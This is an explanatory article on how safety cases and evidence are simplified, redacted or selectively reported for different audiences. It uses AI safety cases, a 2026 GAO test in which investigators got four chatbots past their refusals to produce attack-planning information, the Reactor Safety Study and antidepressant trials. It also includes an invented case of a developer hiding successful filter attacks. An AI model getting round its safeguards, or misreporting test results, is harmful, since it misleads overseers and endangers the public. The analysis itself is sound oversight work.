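# How safety evidence differs by audience: regulators, overseers, outside reviewers and the public

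## Safety cases, their readers and their versions

A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The organisation that builds or operates the system writes the case, and other people rely on it to decide whether to start up a reactor, certify an aircraft or release an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Its readers seldom all receive the same text. A regulator may get several volumes, the board of directors a briefing and the public a few pages. Much of this variation is harmless and some is necessary, but a shorter version can leave readers with a false belief that the longer one would have corrected. Those readers will find the error hard to notice because they do not have the longer version.

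The full version of a safety case is the text before anyone removes anything for a particular reader. The public version is the redacted or summarized text that anyone may read.

### What a safety case contains

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. (Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day.) The objective is the claim the developer has to establish. The argument gives the reasons for believing it, usually as a hierarchy of smaller claims. The evidence supports those smaller claims, and the scope sets the context in which the safety case holds.

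They sketch an illustrative safety case. Its objective is that a model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The argument is that the model could not do such damage even if it tried. The evidence includes test results and a report from outside red-teamers, people who try to make the system fail. The scope is a model that anyone with a free online account can use, and the case lapses once the model has improved beyond a stated margin.

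In a safety case, the developer presents test results and explains why they are enough. As Buhl and colleagues describe the practice, the reader presumes the system unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise. Because it depends on an argument, a safety case is more fragile than a file of test results. If one premise is removed, the conclusion may no longer follow, even if every remaining sentence is true, whereas removing one result from a file leaves the others intact.

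### From reactors to language models

The British nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally assured safety by following set design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics doubted that following the rules made companies think through the dangers of a whole system. Safety cases required developers to do so, and the practice spread to defence, aerospace, cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

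Critics of safety cases hold that an adequate one is very hard to write and review, so a poor one gives false comfort. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on whether the method works, though most practitioners believe it does. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for the characteristic failure, in which a document confirms a decision its authors had already made.

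AI developers took up the idea in 2024. That year the British government's AI Safety Institute (AISI, now the AI Security Institute) made safety cases a research programme, borrowing its definition from a Ministry of Defence standard. It noted that two companies' safety policies already included something similar. Anthropic had sketched "affirmative cases" for more capable future models, and Google DeepMind had made a "safety case with red team validation" one of its levels of protection. AISI thought nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2024. Much of what developers now publish goes by other names. A risk report is a developer's periodic assessment of the severe risks from its models, and it works much like a safety case. A system card, which a developer publishes with a model, describes the model's tests and safeguards.

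Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers adopted the term "safety case" without much of the practice behind it. Engineers in older industries build a safety case from the first design decisions until the system retires. Researchers writing about AI have mostly pictured a developer arguing, at the point of release, that testing found nothing bad. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* draws a comparison with aircraft, which are safe to fly because of the engineering decisions behind them and not merely because test flights succeeded. The timing of a version matters too, because someone who writes the case at the end, wanting to release, knows which conclusion the reader has to reach and can choose evidence to support it.

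### Who reads it

In the process that Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes the safety case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator acts on it. Sometimes a regulator both reviews and decides. Other readers also have decisions to make.

| Reader | What the reader decides | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Board of directors | Whether to train, use or release the system | The conclusion, the best case against it, and any serious disagreement among the staff |
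| Regulator | Whether the developer may go ahead, or has kept the rules | The whole argument, the underlying results including failures, and a way to ask for more |
| Outside reviewer | Whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion | Something close to the full version, and freedom to report disagreement |
| Legislature | Whether to pass a law, fund an agency or open an inquiry | How serious and how widespread the problem is, and whether existing bodies can deal with it |
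| Investors | Whether to buy or hold, and at what price | Risks that could delay a product, bring lawsuits or close a market |
| Public | Whether to use the system, live near it, or object to it | The conclusion in plain words, the size of the remaining risk, and notice of anything missing |

Boards, regulators, legislatures and public inquiries are overseers, which means they have a duty to check the developer. An outside reviewer examines the same evidence independently but has no legal power over the developer, so it depends on what the developer agrees to show.

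How much bad news a reader needs does not depend on how much detail they need. A director with half an hour can skip the statistical appendix, but if it contains the one result that counts against release, the director needs that result more than anyone.

### Good reasons for a second version

No developer would give its full safety case to everyone, and the sketch in *Safety cases for frontier AI* shows several good reasons why. The full version would include the model's size and the amount of computation used to train it, which competitors would like to know. It would name the experts the developer consulted, who may not want the attention. It would also describe how the company watches for misuse, which would help people evade detection, and include the scripts for testing dangerous capabilities, which might themselves contain dangerous material.

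Differences in expertise are another legitimate reason to give readers different versions of a safety case, since a member of the public who gets a paragraph instead of an appendix loses nothing they could have used. AISI's plans reflect several of these reasons. It wants to publish its research on safety cases where it can. When a collaboration is sensitive, it intends to let parties with different expertise inspect the work and to publish only the suitable parts.

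A developer can have both a respectable reason and a less respectable one for removing the same information. A list of successful attacks, for example, is both hazardous and embarrassing to publish, so a developer may remove it for either reason or both.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, had to make choices of this kind in 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, requested by Senator Maggie Hassan and published on 18 November, is nearly the reverse of a safety case, because it offers evidence that four chatbots were not safe enough. MeriTalk (2026), a news site on government technology, reports that investigators randomly assigned two of the chatbots a scenario with an explosive device and the other two a scenario with an attack on the electrical grid. All four chatbots' safeguards responded with refusals, deletions or account suspensions,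 but the investigators got around them and, in under 12 hours on each platform, obtained information that could help someone plan an attack.

GAO named the platforms (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) but labelled their results Platform A to Platform D. It withheld its prompts and its methods of bypassing safeguards. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, gave safety as the reason for leaving out the prompts and the "recipes". Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026) quotes him as saying there had been a "rigorous internal debate" about whether to publish at all.

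The labels were also justified because GAO agreed with Anthropic, the developer of Claude, that there were too few trials to compare platforms. Naming the platforms beside their results would have encouraged readers to compare them.

The companies needed more detail than the public did. In a letter quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, Anthropic's head of federal affairs asked for enough additional detail to reproduce the results and improve the safeguards. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was able to replay the requests behind 325 responses on a newer model. OpenAI found more refusals, though nobody outside the company confirmed this in the report.

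### Five kinds of difference

Two versions of the same evidence can differ because someone simplified, summarized, redacted or altered one of them, or left parts out without saying so. The GAO report and the coverage of it include examples of most of these changes.

Simplification restates a claim in plainer words for readers who could not use the technical ones. When something is lost, it is usually a qualification. In the "Fast Facts" at the top of its web page, GAO wrote that the chatbots had produced "verified, feasible attacks". According to IBTimes UK, GAO called the plans "largely viable" in the body of the report and noted inaccurate maps, overlooked physical barriers, a proposed date that matched no scheduled event, and instructions that GAO had not tested. Someone who read only the Fast Facts would be right about the main point but slightly too confident.

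A summary keeps the main points and leaves out the rest, so two people can summarise the same record accurately and leave opposite impressions. Walsh recalled that representatives of one company had gone through more than 300 of GAO's prompts and classed about a third of the responses as benign, a third as refusals and a third as redirections to something less harmful. That breakdown omits the few answers that mattered. "We got the nefarious information that we were after," FedScoop quotes Walsh as saying, "so in this case, those safeguards didn't work". The company's summary is useful to a reader who wants to know how often the safeguards react, but Hassan had asked whether a determined person can get past them, which Walsh's summary addresses.

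When authors redact a document, they remove information and mark the removal so that readers know something is missing. The familiar mark is a black bar, but a placeholder such as "Platform A" also shows that a name has been removed.

In a silent omission, the author removes something or never includes it, and the reader has no way to notice. Most silent omissions are trivial, since every text leaves out nearly everything. They are serious when the missing part is material, meaning it would likely matter to a reasonable reader's decision or conclusion.

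Alteration changes a claim, so that the two versions contradict each other on a number, a finding or a degree of confidence. It can happen without bad intent. FedScoop reported that two of the chatbots had suggested a drone attack on the grid, whereas GAO had listed one drone attack and one attack with firearms. Anyone can look up GAO's original, but that is rarely possible when the original is a company's internal assessment.

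A half-truth is a statement that is literally true but misleads because of what it leaves out. A summary, a silent omission or even a redaction can create one, so knowing which of these was used in a version of a safety case is not enough to tell whether its reader has been misled.

### Four questions

The law has tests for misleading statements, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has criteria for a developer's redactions. Four simpler questions are enough to compare cases from different industries and decades.

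1. Would the missing part change this reader's conclusion? The answer depends on the reader. A senator deciding whether to hold a hearing does not need to know which chatbot was Platform A, because all four failed. An official choosing a chatbot for a government office would like to know, but GAO's tests could not have told that official which one was safest.

2. Is the gap marked? A reader who sees a mark can ask for the missing part, discount the conclusion or look for someone else who has seen more. Without a mark, the reader will not think to do any of these things.

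3. Is the stated reason true? GAO's reason needs a little work here, because it also wrote that the details "were not novel" and that many were available on the internet, a passage quoted in CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026). If so, what was the harm in printing them? GAO's answer was that the chatbots had assembled in hours what might have taken weeks or months. On that account the danger lay in the assembled plan and in the prompts that produced it, which is what GAO withheld. The reason holds up. It would not have covered, say, the number of attempts that failed.

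4. Can someone with the full version check? The person need not be the reader. It is enough that somebody independent of the author has both texts and is free to say that they disagree. OpenAI, which had the requests to its own chatbot, used its position to object that GAO had not consistently separated ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators and outside research. GAO stood by its findings, but the objection is on record, and readers can weigh it.

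### An invented example: the filter

Suppose a developer puts a filter in front of a chatbot to block requests for help with a biological weapon. Testers try 100 different attacks, and the filter stops 97. The full version gives the count, the method used in each of the three successful attacks, and what the chatbot revealed. The developer then writes three shorter versions.

In one of them the developer reports how many attacks succeeded but withholds the methods: "The filter stopped 97 of 100 attacks. We have removed the description of the three successful attacks because it would help people to repeat them." This does not mislead the public, because the developer reports the failure rate, discloses the omission and gives a plausible reason for it. The same text would be inadequate for a regulator, who has to judge whether the developer has repaired the weakness and cannot do so without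 knowing what it was.

The redaction could still mislead, because "three in a hundred" suggests that attacks succeed by chance. If all three attacks used the same trick, and the trick works every time, then the filter does not stop anyone who knows it, and the figure of 3 per cent describes only people who do not. The developer ought to disclose this, and can do so without revealing the trick.

In another version, the developer rounds the figure and says, "The filter stops about 95 per cent of attacks." The rounding is unlikely to change anyone's decision. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 3 per cent, an attacker has a better than even chance after 23 attempts; with *p* at 5 per cent, after 14. Either way, a patient attacker would probably get through in an afternoon. A set of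 100 tests could not separate the two rates either, because three failures in 100 are compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, with a true failure rate as high as 7.6 per cent.

Rounding up is harder to justify. A reasonable reader might take "virtually 100 per cent" to mean 99.9 per cent and conclude that an attacker needs about 700 attempts, so the rounding here changes the claim.

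The last version says that the filter "had no failures in final testing." The developer had reclassified the three successful attacks as unrealistic, dropped them from the set and rerun the other 97. The sentence is true of that run but misleading. From 97 attacks with no failures, a careful reader would put the failure rate at zero as a best guess and below 3.0 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. From the full record, the best guess is 3 per cent and the upper limit is 7.6 per cent. The three dropped attacks were also the most informative part of the evidence, because they showed that the searchers could break the filter. As AISI point out, a failed search for weaknesses is reassuring only if there is reason to trust the searchers, for instance because they are capable and have an incentive to succeed.

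This version does badly on all four questions. The missing part would change the conclusion of a director, a regulator or a member of the public. The omission is unmarked, and the developer gives no testable reason for it. Only someone with the full version would find the three attacks, and the word "final" gives that person little reason to look for them.

The same sentence could be honest if the developer had repaired the filter, then tried the three old attacks again along with 100 new ones, and none had got through. The developer could write that three attacks succeeded at first, that engineers changed the filter, and that no attack succeeded afterwards. A regulator would still want to know who chose the new attacks, since a developer who knows what the filter can stop could pick attacks that it was sure to block.

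## The US Reactor Safety Study and its executive summary, 1965–1979

In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) published WASH-740, an estimate of the worst damage that an accident at a large nuclear reactor could do. Congress needed an upper limit because it was considering a law under which the government would compensate the public. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), no commercial plant was yet running and engineers had no good way to predict how likely an accident was, so WASH-740 included little about probability.

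The AEC updated WASH-740 in 1964 and 1965 but did not publish the update. In 1965 it wrote to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy about the work, and the papers became public in 1973. The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a group critical of the industry's safety record, writes in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* that the AEC released an accident study that year only after someone leaked it to the group. UCS identifies this as the original 1957 study, but that had long been public, so UCS has probably confused it with the update.

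Readers of the 1957 text could not have learned from it that newer work existed. The government's next study, by contrast, was published as a document nearly a foot thick, but most people read only the short summary that came with it.

### How the study worked

The AEC began the Reactor Safety Study, also called WASH-1400, in 1972, under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Sixty people worked on it for three years, and it cost about four million dollars. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in January 1975, published the final version that October. Rasmussen's team used event trees and fault trees to estimate the probability of reactor accidents as well as their consequences.

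An event tree starts with a failure and follows its possible consequences, branching wherever a safety system might work or fail. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and works backward to the combinations of causes that could produce it.

In an invented reactor, a cooling pipe has a 1 in 100 chance of breaking each year. At the next branch of the event tree, the emergency cooling either works or fails. Engineers draw a fault tree to find out how often it fails. It fails if the power supply fails, which happens 0.75 per cent of the time, or if both its pumps fail. Each pump fails 5 per cent of the time, so both fail together 0.25 per cent of the time, and the cooling fails about 1 per cent of the time in total. At the last branch, the sprays that wash radioactivity out of the building's air also fail 1 time in 100. The chance of a large release is then 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100,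 or one in a million per year.

This method lets analysts estimate an accident's probability without waiting for one to happen. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) point out in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that the separate failures happen often enough to study. But multiplying their probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. If a fire had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing all three at once, the true risk would be about a hundred times higher than the calculated one.

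In March 1975, while Rasmussen's team was still at work, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent, which engineers call a common cause failure. The operators eventually lost control of all eleven relief valves, but workers repaired them in time. Rasmussen's team had not identified fire as an important way for an accident to start.

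The team estimated the chance of a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts, at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. For the 100 reactors it expected to be running by about 1980, that meant a 1 in 200 chance each year that at least one would melt down.

### The summary beside the main report

Rasmussen's team did state its uncertainty in the executive summary, writing in notes under the charts that the probabilities could be five times too high or too low. But in the text, it gave no range for its claim that non-nuclear events were "about 10,000 times more likely" to kill large numbers of people. A yearly chance of 1 in 200 comes to about 14 per cent over 30 years, but with a factor of 5 either way it could be anything from 3 to 53 per cent.

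The main report discussed the method's weaknesses more openly than the summary did. In its first chapter the team quoted the AEC's 1972 expectation that the results would "of necessity" be imprecise in some respects, and acknowledged that engineers using these techniques had generally obtained failure rates so low that they contradicted common experience. The team grew more confident as the work went on, but readers of the summary learned only that the Defense Department and NASA had developed the methods and that their use was increasing. The summary also lacked the main report's section on the study's limitations, although it did include the team's concession that it could not prove it had considered every possible accident.

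The treatment of delayed cancers did more to change a reader's impression. The team gave them their own section and graphs in the main report, but the summary's charts of deaths counted only people who would die soon after an accident. The team explained in a footnote that comparable figures for the long-term effects of other kinds of accident did not exist.

Several pages later, a table gave the delayed effects of an accident with a one in a million chance per reactor per year. Such an accident would cause 170 extra cancers a year among 10 million people, who would normally have 17,000 a year. The team called such increases difficult to detect, which is true of a 1 per cent rise, but it expected the extra cancers to continue for decades. At 170 a year for 30 years, they would total about 5,100, or somewhat fewer if the rate fell over time, as the team expected. By the team's figures, an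 accident of the same probability would cause fewer than ten early deaths.

This affects the summary's most memorable comparison. The team calculated that 100 reactors had a one in a million chance per year of an accident killing 1,000 people or more, the same as the chance of a meteorite doing so by striking a US population centre. That holds only for early deaths. The accident in the table has a one in a million chance per year for each reactor, or 1 in 10,000 for 100 reactors. If most of the cancers it caused were fatal, an accident that eventually killed more than 1,000 people would be about 100 times as likely as the meteorite strike. Readers could work this out from the summary alone, but few would think to do so.

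The NRC simplified the findings further in its press release. The team had compared the chances of accidents that kill many people, but the NRC wrote that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to produce "fatal accidents" than other human activities. Intelligence summaries lost caveats in much the same way.

### The Lewis review

Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee on interior affairs, wrote to the NRC with misgivings about the study, particularly its executive summary. In July 1977 the NRC set up a seven-member review group under Harold Lewis, a professor at the University of California at Santa Barbara. It asked the group to clarify the study's achievements and limitations, assess other experts' comments and the replies to them, examine the state of risk assessment, and recommend whether and how the NRC should use it.

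The members included past critics and defenders of the study, as well as people who had taken no part in the dispute. They spent a year taking testimony from NRC staff, the industry and outside critics. They reviewed only the final version of the study and worked through its statistics, data and medical assumptions.

Lewis and colleagues criticised how Rasmussen's team estimated the probability that three neighbouring control rods, which shut down the reactor, would all fail. A single rod failed about 1 time in 10,000. If the rods failed independently, the chance that all three would fail was one in a trillion. If one failure in a hundred also disabled the other two rods, the chance was one in a million. The team treated these figures as lower and upper bounds and took the square root of their product, which gave one in a billion. An ordinary average would have given one in two million, which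 is 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". The practical error was probably much smaller than a factor of 500, since NRC staff later estimated the chance of a failed shutdown at four to five times the study's figure.

The group concluded that the study's uncertainty was greater than a factor of 5, though it could not offer a better figure. Some of the data were very sparse. The study team had analysed two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others without allowing for the extra uncertainty. For delayed cancers, the group thought expert estimates went as high as five times the study's, and certainly no higher than ten times.

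It could not determine whether the estimate of the overall probability of a core melt was too high or too low, because there were errors in both directions. Some errors raised the estimated risk. For example, Rasmussen's team had given operators too little credit for improvising in an emergency, and the way it smoothed some figures made the risk look higher.

Even so, understating the uncertainty also meant understating the average. The study gave medians, which some readers took for averages. In the team's skewed, log-normal distributions, the average is higher than the median, and the gap grows with the uncertainty. If 90 per cent of the probability lies within a factor of 5 of the median, the average is about 1.6 times the median. With a factor of 10, it is about 2.7 times.

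The group judged the executive summary separately and called it "a poor description of the contents of the report". It explained that a long technical study normally has a summary for decision-makers who are short of time, a main report for serious readers and appendices for specialists. This summary was really for the public, and its tone was "generally soothing". Policy makers were also more likely to read it than any other part of the report, and it reassured them rather than helping them make decisions.

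The group also praised the study as conscientious, honest and a substantial advance on earlier work. It considered event trees and fault trees sound and wanted the NRC to use them more. One member, Frank von Hippel of Princeton University, doubted that these methods could show with confidence that a core melt was as unlikely as the study claimed. The group credited Rasmussen's team with the first systematic calculation of delayed cancers and other long-term effects, results that had little prominence in the summary.

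The group also complained that the NRC had neglected one of the study's most useful findings, which was that small coolant leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed a good deal to the risk. In March 1979, six months after the group reported, a small loss of coolant and a series of operator mistakes led to a partial core melt at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

### The defence

Rasmussen's team had a reasonable case for comparing early deaths with early deaths. The footnote disclosed the choice, and the team said in the summary that it was not judging whether nuclear risks were acceptable. It had also circulated a draft, received about 90 letters and published its replies in an appendix. The AEC's own regulatory staff were among the commenters, and their *Review of the Reactor Safety Study* (1974) suggested ways to explain and justify the methods and results better. The Lewis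 group thought the team had ignored or evaded some of the good criticisms.

Lewis and Rasmussen may have largely agreed about the uncertainty. In a television interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis said he thought Rasmussen agreed that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity industry's research body, defended the numbers more firmly. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argues that the results were too optimistic by a factor of less than 4 at most, and were probably quite pessimistic. According to *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* (1981), EPRI concluded that the study had perhaps understated its error bounds, but not necessarily "greatly". If EPRI was right, the true risk lay within the study's original error bounds of a factor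 of 5. That would vindicate the calculations but not the summary, because its charts left out delayed deaths.

### What the NRC withdrew

On 18 January 1979 the NRC issued a statement accepting the review group's findings, and its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent the statement to three congressional committee chairmen. The NRC withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary, said it no longer regarded the study's numerical estimate of the overall risk of a reactor accident as reliable, and agreed that the peer review had been inadequate. People sometimes describe the statement as a rejection of the whole study, but it was narrower than that.

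The Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not withdraw the study. It told its staff to keep using the parts whose data and methods were good enough, and it supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment, the general name for this kind of analysis. Staff could use the study's probabilities to compare designs if they took the criticisms into account, but not as the main basis for a regulatory decision.

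The NRC also tried to reach people who had already read the summary. It instructed staff to send the Lewis report and the new statement to every known recipient of the study, and to enclose both with any future copies. Anyone who used the study's overall results to compare nuclear risks with other risks now had to mention the wide uncertainty. Staff also had to review earlier letters and statements, and check how far past licensing decisions had relied on the study's estimates.

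### Checking a summary against its source

A reviewer can test a summary by comparing each of its main claims with the passage it is based on. The comparison shows whether the numbers match, whether they count the same deaths over the same period, and whether the summary has dropped a range or a condition. Anyone could have done this for the Reactor Safety Study, because the NRC published the main report and the appendices along with the summary. The rule that now requires US nuclear licensees to give the regulator complete information would not have helped, because the regulator itself issued the summary.

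The method depends on a source that reviewers can follow. Lewis and colleagues called the study "inscrutable" and found it very hard to trace a calculation from beginning to end. About thirty pages on common cause failures appeared word for word in both the main report and an appendix, and another appendix referred readers to both places without noting that the text was the same. The review took seven experts a year, and they finished almost three years after the NRC published the summary.

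A reviewer who only compared the texts would also have missed some of the most serious faults. Such a reviewer would have accepted the factor of 5, for example, because it came from the study itself. The group had to go back to the data and redo parts of the analysis to find that the factor was too small.

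## Antidepressant trials: what the FDA saw and what doctors read

Doctors who prescribed antidepressants in the 1990s relied on articles in medical journals. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a company may sell a drug, held a fuller record of the same trials. Unlike readers of the Reactor Safety Study, who could check its summary against the main report, doctors could not check the articles against the FDA's record. When researchers compared the two, they found that 94 per cent of the trials in the journals looked successful, but only 51 per cent of those in the FDA's files did.

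### A record filed in advance

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use to support its application. It states in advance, in a document called a protocol, how it will collect and analyse the data. It also names a primary outcome, the measurement that will decide whether the trial succeeds, such as the average fall in patients' scores on a depression scale. After the trial, the company reports the result on that outcome and gives the raw data to the FDA, whose statisticians check the analysis.

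Filing a trial's protocol in advance prevents a company from choosing its primary outcome after seeing the results. Otherwise it could often make a useless drug look effective, because researchers measure many things in a trial. If they test 20 outcomes of such a drug, on average one will pass the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance by chance. Anyone with the list of registered trials can also see which ones never reached a journal.

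The FDA's file is therefore a good but imperfect standard for checking journal articles. It omits trials that companies ran after approval, and the public copy has had gaps. According to *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, an analysis of six antidepressants, the FDA answered a freedom-of-information request without giving the average improvement in nine sound trials. In all nine, the drug had not done significantly better than a placebo.

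### Seventy-four trials in two records

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004 with the published articles on the same trials. Erick Turner, a former FDA drug reviewer, and his group collected the agency's reviews of 74 trials, which involved 12,564 adult patients. For the eight older drugs, they had to borrow paper copies that colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. They then searched databases and wrote to the manufacturers to find an article on each trial.

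The group recorded how the FDA had judged each trial on its primary outcome. They classed a trial as questionable if the drug failed on the primary outcome but did well on several others, or if the trial could not show whether the drug worked. Few of the articles identified a primary outcome, so the group used the first comparison of drug and placebo in the results.

| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published, agreeing with the FDA | Published as positive, against the FDA's judgement | Not published |
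|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

The FDA judged 38 of the 74 antidepressant trials in its file positive (51 per cent). Doctors could read journal reports of 51 of these trials, and 48 of those looked positive (94 per cent), including 11 that the FDA had not judged positive. Journals reported 37 of the 38 positive trials (97 per cent) in agreement with the FDA's verdict, but only 3 of the other 36 (8 per cent).

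Nine of the 11 articles with a changed message left out the result on the primary outcome. The other two gave it less prominence than a more favourable result. Doctors could not have noticed the change without the FDA's reviews, however carefully they read the articles.

Turner and colleagues also compared the drugs' effect sizes in the FDA's data and in the journals. The effect size is the difference between the average results on drug and placebo, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much patients' scores vary). It was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, or 32 per cent higher. For individual drugs, the increase ranged from 11 to 69 per cent. If scores on a depression scale have a standard deviation of 8 points, the overall increase raises the drugs' advantage over placebo from about 2.5 points to 3.3.

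Leaving out whole trials caused more of this inflation than the way articles presented the published ones did. The effect size was 0.37 when calculated from the FDA's figures for only the published trials, so the missing trials added roughly 0.06 and the articles' presentation added another 0.04.

All 12 drugs still did better than placebo when the group combined the FDA's data, so doctors were right that the drugs worked but overestimated how well. The comparison could not show whether companies had failed to submit unfavourable results or journals had rejected them. The group excluded articles that covered several trials at once, so some of the 23 trials it counted as unpublished had appeared in print in those articles.

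Busy doctors may read only an article's abstract, the short summary at the top. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* covers these 74 trials and 31 others. Journals reported 15 of the unfavourable trials as unfavourable, but five of those 15 articles had abstracts that concluded the treatment was effective. Selective reporting extends well beyond depression trials. *Reporting bias in medical research* identifies it in treatments for 40 medical conditions.

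### What improved with newer drugs

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA had judged 15 of the 30 trials positive, and journals published all 15 as positive. Seven of the other 15 (47 per cent) were published with their unfavourable results. For the older drugs, the figure was 11 per cent by the 2022 count, which differed by one trial from the 2008 count.

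For the newer drugs, the effect size was 0.24 in the FDA's data and 0.29 in the journals, so the inflation had halved from 0.10 to 0.05. Relative inflation fell less, from 32 per cent to about 21 per cent, because the newer drugs had a weaker measured effect. The gap disappeared when the group counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. But the FDA approves the doses that do well in trials, so this restriction also removes much of the unfavourable evidence.

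The improvement varied by drug. Journals accurately reported every trial of levomilnacipran and vortioxetine, the two newest. Vilazodone's manufacturers had run seven trials, but doctors could read about only the two that succeeded. Two unfavourable trials of desvenlafaxine appeared in a single article that pooled their results. The article's main analysis handled dropouts differently from the original plan, which made the pooled result significant. The trials' separate results, which were not significant, began on the fifth page of the results section.

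### Study 329

Between 1994 and 1997, the drug company SmithKline Beecham, which later became part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), enrolled 275 adolescents with major depression in Study 329. Doctors gave them paroxetine, the older antidepressant imipramine, or a placebo for eight weeks. The protocol's two primary outcomes were the average fall in the Hamilton depression scale score and the share of patients whose score halved or fell to 8 or below. The planners considered a difference of 4 points large enough to matter to patients.

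In 2001 Martin Keller and his co-authors published the results and concluded that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective" for adolescents. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, which draws on documents released in a lawsuit, reports that a writer at a medical communications company produced every draft. The named authors contributed little to the revisions. SmithKline Beecham sent the article to doctors who were prescribing the drug to adolescents.

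The FDA's reviewer reached a different conclusion in 2002. *No correction, no retraction, no apology, no comment* (Doshi, 2015) quotes the reviewer as calling the study "a failed trial" because neither drug had significantly outperformed the placebo. According to the New York attorney general, US doctors wrote over two million paroxetine prescriptions for children and adolescents in 2002, although the FDA had not approved the drug for them.

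In 2013 a group of researchers asked GSK whether it would correct the published account of Study 329, and GSK did not offer to. Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015) therefore reanalysed the trial themselves in *Restoring Study 329*. They had the company's internal study report, the individual patient data and the case report forms on which clinicians had recorded what happened to each patient. The forms ran to about 77,000 pages, and GSK provided them only through a remote connection so slow to use that the group checked the forms for just 93 of the 275 patients.

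Scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo. The 1.6-point difference was well short of 4 and was not statistically significant. The share of patients who responded did not differ significantly either. The group's figures for these outcomes matched those in the company's report. The 2001 article reported significant benefits only on four other outcomes, none of them in the protocol.

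The accounts of harm differed more. The 2001 article listed five patients on paroxetine with suicidal or self-injuring behaviour, the company's report listed seven, and Le Noury and colleagues counted 11. The numbers for placebo were one, one and two. The increase from seven to 11 came partly from including the weeks when patients were coming off the drug, and Le Noury's group acknowledged that others might classify a few cases differently.

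The coding of adverse events also hid some of the harm. The company had coded most of the suicidal events as "emotional lability", and the 2001 article put psychiatric events in the same category as headaches and dizziness. That category had 115 events on paroxetine and 65 on placebo, in groups of similar size. Without the headaches and dizziness, the numbers are 61 and 15, so the ratio rises from less than 2 to about 4. Copying errors affected the two groups about equally. About 14 per cent of the adverse events on the paroxetine forms and 13 per cent of those on the placebo forms were missing from the company's list.

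Keller, Birmaher and colleagues (2016) replied that they had openly reported the failure on both primary outcomes. They said that the academic authors, not the company, had added the other outcomes before anyone knew which patients had taken which drug. By then, specialists had come to doubt that the Hamilton scale suited young people. They argued that the results, together with the evidence that paroxetine worked in adults, justified their conclusion at the time.

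The original authors also accused the reanalysts of bias, one of whom, Jon Jureidini, had been an expert witness in lawsuits against GSK. They objected that the forms checked were not a random sample and that the people recoding the harms knew which treatment each patient had received, although Le Noury and colleagues reported that they coded without knowing. They added that the increase in suicidal behaviour in Study 329 was not statistically significant. But the trial was too small to show whether the drug raised the risk. Its results were compatible with anything from less than half the risk on placebo to 33 times as much. When the FDA combined the trials of similar antidepressants in young people, it found that the drugs roughly doubled the risk.

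The dispute over effectiveness depends largely on when the original authors chose the four extra outcomes. According to the company's report, the outcomes were part of an analysis plan from about two months before blinding ended. The reanalysts repeatedly asked GSK for the plan but never received it, and the company had not filed the change as a protocol amendment, although its own rules required this. Even if the original authors are right about the timing, the company's report compared each drug with placebo on 28 outcomes, and a useless drug would produce about 1.4 significant results by chance. Four is more than that, but measures of the same illness tend to rise and fall together, so four significant results are weak evidence. The 2001 article showed that the primary outcomes had failed but did not disclose that the successful ones were late additions.

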